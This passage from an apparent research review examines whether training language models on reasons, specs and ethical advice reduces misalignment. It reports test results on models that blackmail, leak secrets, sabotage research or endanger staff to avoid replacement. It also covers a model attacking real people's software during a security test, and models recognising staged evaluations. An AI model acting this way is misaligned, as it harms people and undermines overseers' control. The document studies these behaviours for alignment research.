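Li and colleagues then tried the method on *agentic misalignment*, harmful actions a model takes in staged dilemmas to protect itself or its goals. In their tests, the model works as a company's email agent and discovers that the company may replace it. It could prevent this by, for example, leaking company secrets or putting an employee in danger.

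The spec for this experiment explained how fear of termination can distort judgement and why an agent with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that the ends justify the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were single exchanges with a user, without tools. These are the average rates of misaligned behaviour:

| Model | Before this training | Demonstrations with written reasoning | Documents, then demonstrations |
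|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Documents alone did much worse than the combination. On both models, documents followed by demonstrations *without* reasoning did better than demonstrations with reasoning and no documents. The reasons therefore don't have to appear next to the actions they explain.

The researchers kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens and varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen2.5-32B reached a similar rate using about a fortieth of the demonstrations, though this comparison doesn't count the documents themselves. On Qwen3-32B, demonstrations with reasoning caught up at the largest sizes, but both methods' rates were then too close to zero for the test to show which was better.

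The test was also closer to the training than it may look. Its format was new, but the spec dealt with self-preservation, which the test measures. The result is good evidence that a model can apply a principle learned in conversation to its actions, but weaker evidence that it would handle a moral problem the documents never discuss.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues compared three specs that shared the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one added the reasons for them, and one added detailed subrules until it was as long as the version with reasons. Both additions reduced misalignment, but the reasons did more to stop models from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify a harmful act. On Qwen2.5, the rate of such reinterpretation fell from 20% to 2% with reasons and to 12% with subrules. On Qwen3, it fell from 6% to 0% with reasons and to 2% with subrules.

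### Refusals with more and less deliberation

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic first tried training Claude on scenarios very similar to those used to test it. They had Claude generate scenarios in which an AI could achieve a strong goal unethically, and kept about 10,000 responses in which the AI didn't do so. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on these responses had surprisingly little effect on its behaviour in the test scenarios, which involved blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

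The researchers then generated new responses with extra instructions in the prompt. In the best version, they told Claude to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They removed the instructions before training and again kept only responses that avoided the unethical option.

| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
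|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals with more ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| The same kind, in a larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The difference between 15% and 3% is striking, but it doesn't quite isolate the effect of adding reasons to the same actions. In an example that Kutasov and colleagues give from the first set, the AI refuses to sabotage a rival system and says that doing so "would compromise my integrity", though most of its response is about how the rival threatens its goals. In an example from the second set, the AI considers whether changing performance data would be falsification, and plans to document the problem openly and go through proper channels. The second set therefore has more ethical reasoning, and perhaps better conduct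 too.

The last row of the table is the most interesting because its data look so unlike the test. In this "difficult advice" set, the user faces the dilemma, not the AI. In one conversation, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network automated defences should be able to affect without human approval. Claude declines to choose a number, asks what caused an earlier automated blackout, and suggests ways to speed up human approval. Three million tokens of this advice matched the result of the 85-million-token set, which closely resembles the test.

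The quality of the advice mattered a lot. In the final step, Claude compared each conversation with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution and rewrote the response to fit it better. Without that step, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 19%, so moving from agentic scenarios to advice gave little benefit by itself. Leaving out an earlier step that improved the users' questions raised the rate only to 2%, within the margin of error.

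Training on scenarios close to the test also made the test less informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did train on such scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models. Those models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is suggestive at best. The experiments on Sonnet 4 give better evidence. On a broader automated alignment assessment, the model trained on difficult advice scored best overall on misaligned behaviour, ahead of the models trained on either the smaller or the larger set of test-like scenarios.

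Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs, in which a narrator can describe a character's reasons as well as its actions. In another experiment, training on a large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though few of the stories were about anything related to blackmail. The benefit of the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

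### A written reason is also behaviour

In the datasets from *Teaching Claude Why*, the reasoning is part of the answer the user sees, so fine-tuning trains the model to match it in the same way as the decision. Teaching reasons therefore gives the imitator another statistic to match, the explanation that goes with each action, but doesn't give it direct access to the demonstrator's values.

Explanations can still help a lot because they distinguish demonstrators who act the same way, which reduces the ambiguity in IRL. But an imitator can match both the actions and the explanations without connecting them.

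Suppose a planning official turns down every bribe and writes each time that accepting would be unfair to other applicants. One imitator learns to check whether accepting a favour would be unfair, and to refuse if it would. Another learns to refuse when a letter offers money and, as a separate habit, to write a sentence about fairness. Both match the official's record. If an applicant offers a free holiday instead of money, the first imitator refuses it, while the second accepts and may still write a sentence about fairness.

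Something similar can happen in capable models. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an Anthropic model that had tried to attack real people's software during a security test by the UK AI Security Institute. In simulated replications, the model frequently attacked even in cases where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

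*Self-CTRL* (2026) finds that standard training doesn't generally make a model's explanations agree with its behaviour. Developers can train for this agreement by changing the explanations to predict the behaviour better or by changing the behaviour to fit the explanations. Changing the explanations makes the model describe what it already does more accurately, but only changing the behaviour makes it act more in line with the values it states.

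The evidence from value training is mixed. Kutasov and colleagues found that models which recalled more of the constitution did better on open-ended questions and the blackmail test, so they had learned more than how to recite it. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they think themselves, and that gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. In a sabotage scenario, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI had a name other than Claude. The models may therefore have learned good values partly as traits of Claude, a character they don't always play.

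Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes training Gemini 3 Flash on documents about its intended traits. Early versions could list the traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. The team spent many weeks on the documents without good results. Fine-tuning on example conversations, however, improved behaviour in all four of the team's safety tests, each of which differed from the training data in some important way.

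### What training on one value does to the others

A constitution contains many values, and training on one can change how a model treats the rest. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, measured this for 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, such as giving honest feedback on creative work and avoiding a preachy tone. They trained separate copies of four base models on one value each, using two methods. The first was SFT. The second used pairs of responses in which one served the value better, and was applied to the 49 values that had enough pairs.

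They tested the models on 11,188 scenarios in which two values conflict. If a model's score for some value is $a$ before training and $a'$ afterwards, the shift is

$$G = \frac{a'-a}{1-a} \;\text{ if } a' \ge a, \qquad G = \frac{a'-a}{a} \;\text{ if } a' < a.$$

Suppose training on tact changes a model's score for honesty. If the score rises from 0.60 to 0.70, it closes a quarter of the gap to a perfect score of 1, so $G = 0.25$. If it falls to 0.45 instead, it loses a quarter of its original value, so $G = -0.25$.

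On average, training on a value closed 26% to 42% of the gap for that value, depending on the model and method. The effects on other values were smaller but still considerable. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on pairs, the average shift was 0.33 for the target value, and the average absolute shift was 0.18 for the others. In the worst case, training on one value cut the score for another by 79%.

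Liu and colleagues tried to predict these shifts before training. Comparing the wording of two values' descriptions hardly helped. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.05 with the actual shifts, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect ordering. They did better by recording a model's internal activations on responses that supported a value and on responses that opposed it, taking the difference, and comparing these differences across values. The best methods of this kind reached 0.45. Even comparing the wording of example responses worked much better than comparing descriptions.

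A developer therefore can't tell much about how values will interact by reading their definitions. This doesn't contradict the cheese experiment, in which models were trained on long explanations of a value. Liu and colleagues trained their models on behaviour, and used short descriptions of the values only to make predictions.

The pattern of shifts was very similar across models trained by the same method, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.94. Between the two methods, the correlations were only 0.58 to 0.69, even for the same base model. The side effects of training a value therefore seem to depend more on the method than on which of these models is trained. But the methods also used different data, so either the training objective or the examples could explain the difference.

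The activations also helped predict how firmly a model keeps to a set of values. Liu and colleagues trained models on 64 sets of six values, then inserted a reply that violated those values into each model's conversations and asked it to continue. Models trained on values with similar activations were more likely to return to them (a correlation of 0.43). A constitution whose values fit together may therefore be easier to instil, though "fit" here means similarity in the model's activations, not philosophical consistency.

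### Other explanations for the improvement

Some of the benefit attributed to teaching reasons may come from more varied data. Kutasov and colleagues added tool definitions and more complicated system prompts to ordinary safety training. Although the tools were useless for the tasks, the model improved faster on the agentic tests. Variety is less likely to explain the effect of rewriting the advice, because the rewriting changed the responses but not the range of dilemmas.

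A model may also improve broadly without being taught reasons explicitly. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The model improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside its training, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure.

Documents about AI safety might also just make the subject more prominent, whatever they recommend. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested this in March 2026 by training one model on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well and another on the same number about AIs that choose badly. After further training in reasoning, the first model did better on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents. In conversational tests less like the documents, the two models scored similarly, and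 at least as well as a model trained without such documents. In agentic tests, all three scored about the same on average.

This is a strong reason not to assume that training on good stories makes a model behave well. But OpenAI left out safety training after the documents to isolate their effect, and Li and colleagues also found that documents had much less effect without demonstrations. OpenAI's documents described fictional choices, whereas Li and colleagues' explained a spec meant for the model itself. Prominence can't explain the cheese result, because both models had documents about their own values and came to prefer different things. It could explain part of the fall in agentic misalignment, for which the researchers didn't report a comparison with documents that gave bad reasons.

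A model might also behave well because it recognises a staged dilemma. OpenAI's researchers suggest that documents on alignment could teach a model what such tests look like. The models in *Teaching Claude Why* finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so they couldn't have known it, but they could still have noticed that it looked contrived. Believing that a scenario is staged doesn't always improve behaviour, though. The model in the UK incident often concluded, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated, and attacked them.

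### When a model writes the demonstrations

In most of these experiments, a language model produces the demonstrations. For the difficult advice, people at Anthropic wrote the constitution and the instructions, while Claude invented the dilemmas, answered them and revised the answers. The student therefore matches an earlier model's interpretation of human values, and it can learn any misreading of the constitution along with the good advice.

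Sonnet 4 also wrote much of the data that other copies of Sonnet 4 learned from, and hidden traits pass most easily between models with a shared starting point. The extra instructions may have changed Claude's writing in ways no reader would notice, and some of the fall from 15% to 3% could have come from those changes instead of the readable reasoning. Having an unrelated model paraphrase the responses before training would help test this possibility.

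Model-written data can have misleading averages too. The Google DeepMind team wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, so they generated reasonable examples of it doing so. But nearly every example called for clarification, and the model learned to ask for it all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?". It had matched the rate of clarifying questions in the examples without learning which requests needed them.

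### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison of matching targets would use one set of dilemmas and one demonstrator. Copies of the same model would learn from the same responses, but each would match something different: the decision alone, the decision with its reasons, the full token probabilities if the demonstrator is a model, or features of the whole response. The copy that matched only decisions could also train on neutral text to make up for having fewer words to learn from.

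The test also has to show whether any benefit comes from the reasons themselves. Researchers could keep every decision word for word and change only the explanation. In one version the planning official refuses bribes because they are unfair, and in another because the rules forbid them. A third version could attach each explanation to the wrong case. The imitators would then face a situation where the two reasons lead to different decisions, such as being asked to move a friend's application to the front when the rules allow it. If the reasons guide conduct, the imitator trained on fairness should refuse and the one trained on rules should agree. If mismatched explanations work as well as the right ones, the benefit probably comes from longer answers or moral vocabulary.

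The cheese and odd-one-out experiments have roughly this design, but with trivial preferences. The closest study of serious conduct is Li and colleagues' comparison of three specs. All three specs recommend the same behaviour, so the comparison measures how reliably a model follows the rules, not which reasons it acts on.

Human demonstrators would make the test harder to score but more useful. Researchers could also ask the same people to decide the test cases and to say which of their earlier decisions they now consider mistakes. The tests should look like ordinary work, and researchers should measure how often each imitator treats them as staged, since training on moral dilemmas could make a model better at recognizing a dilemma.
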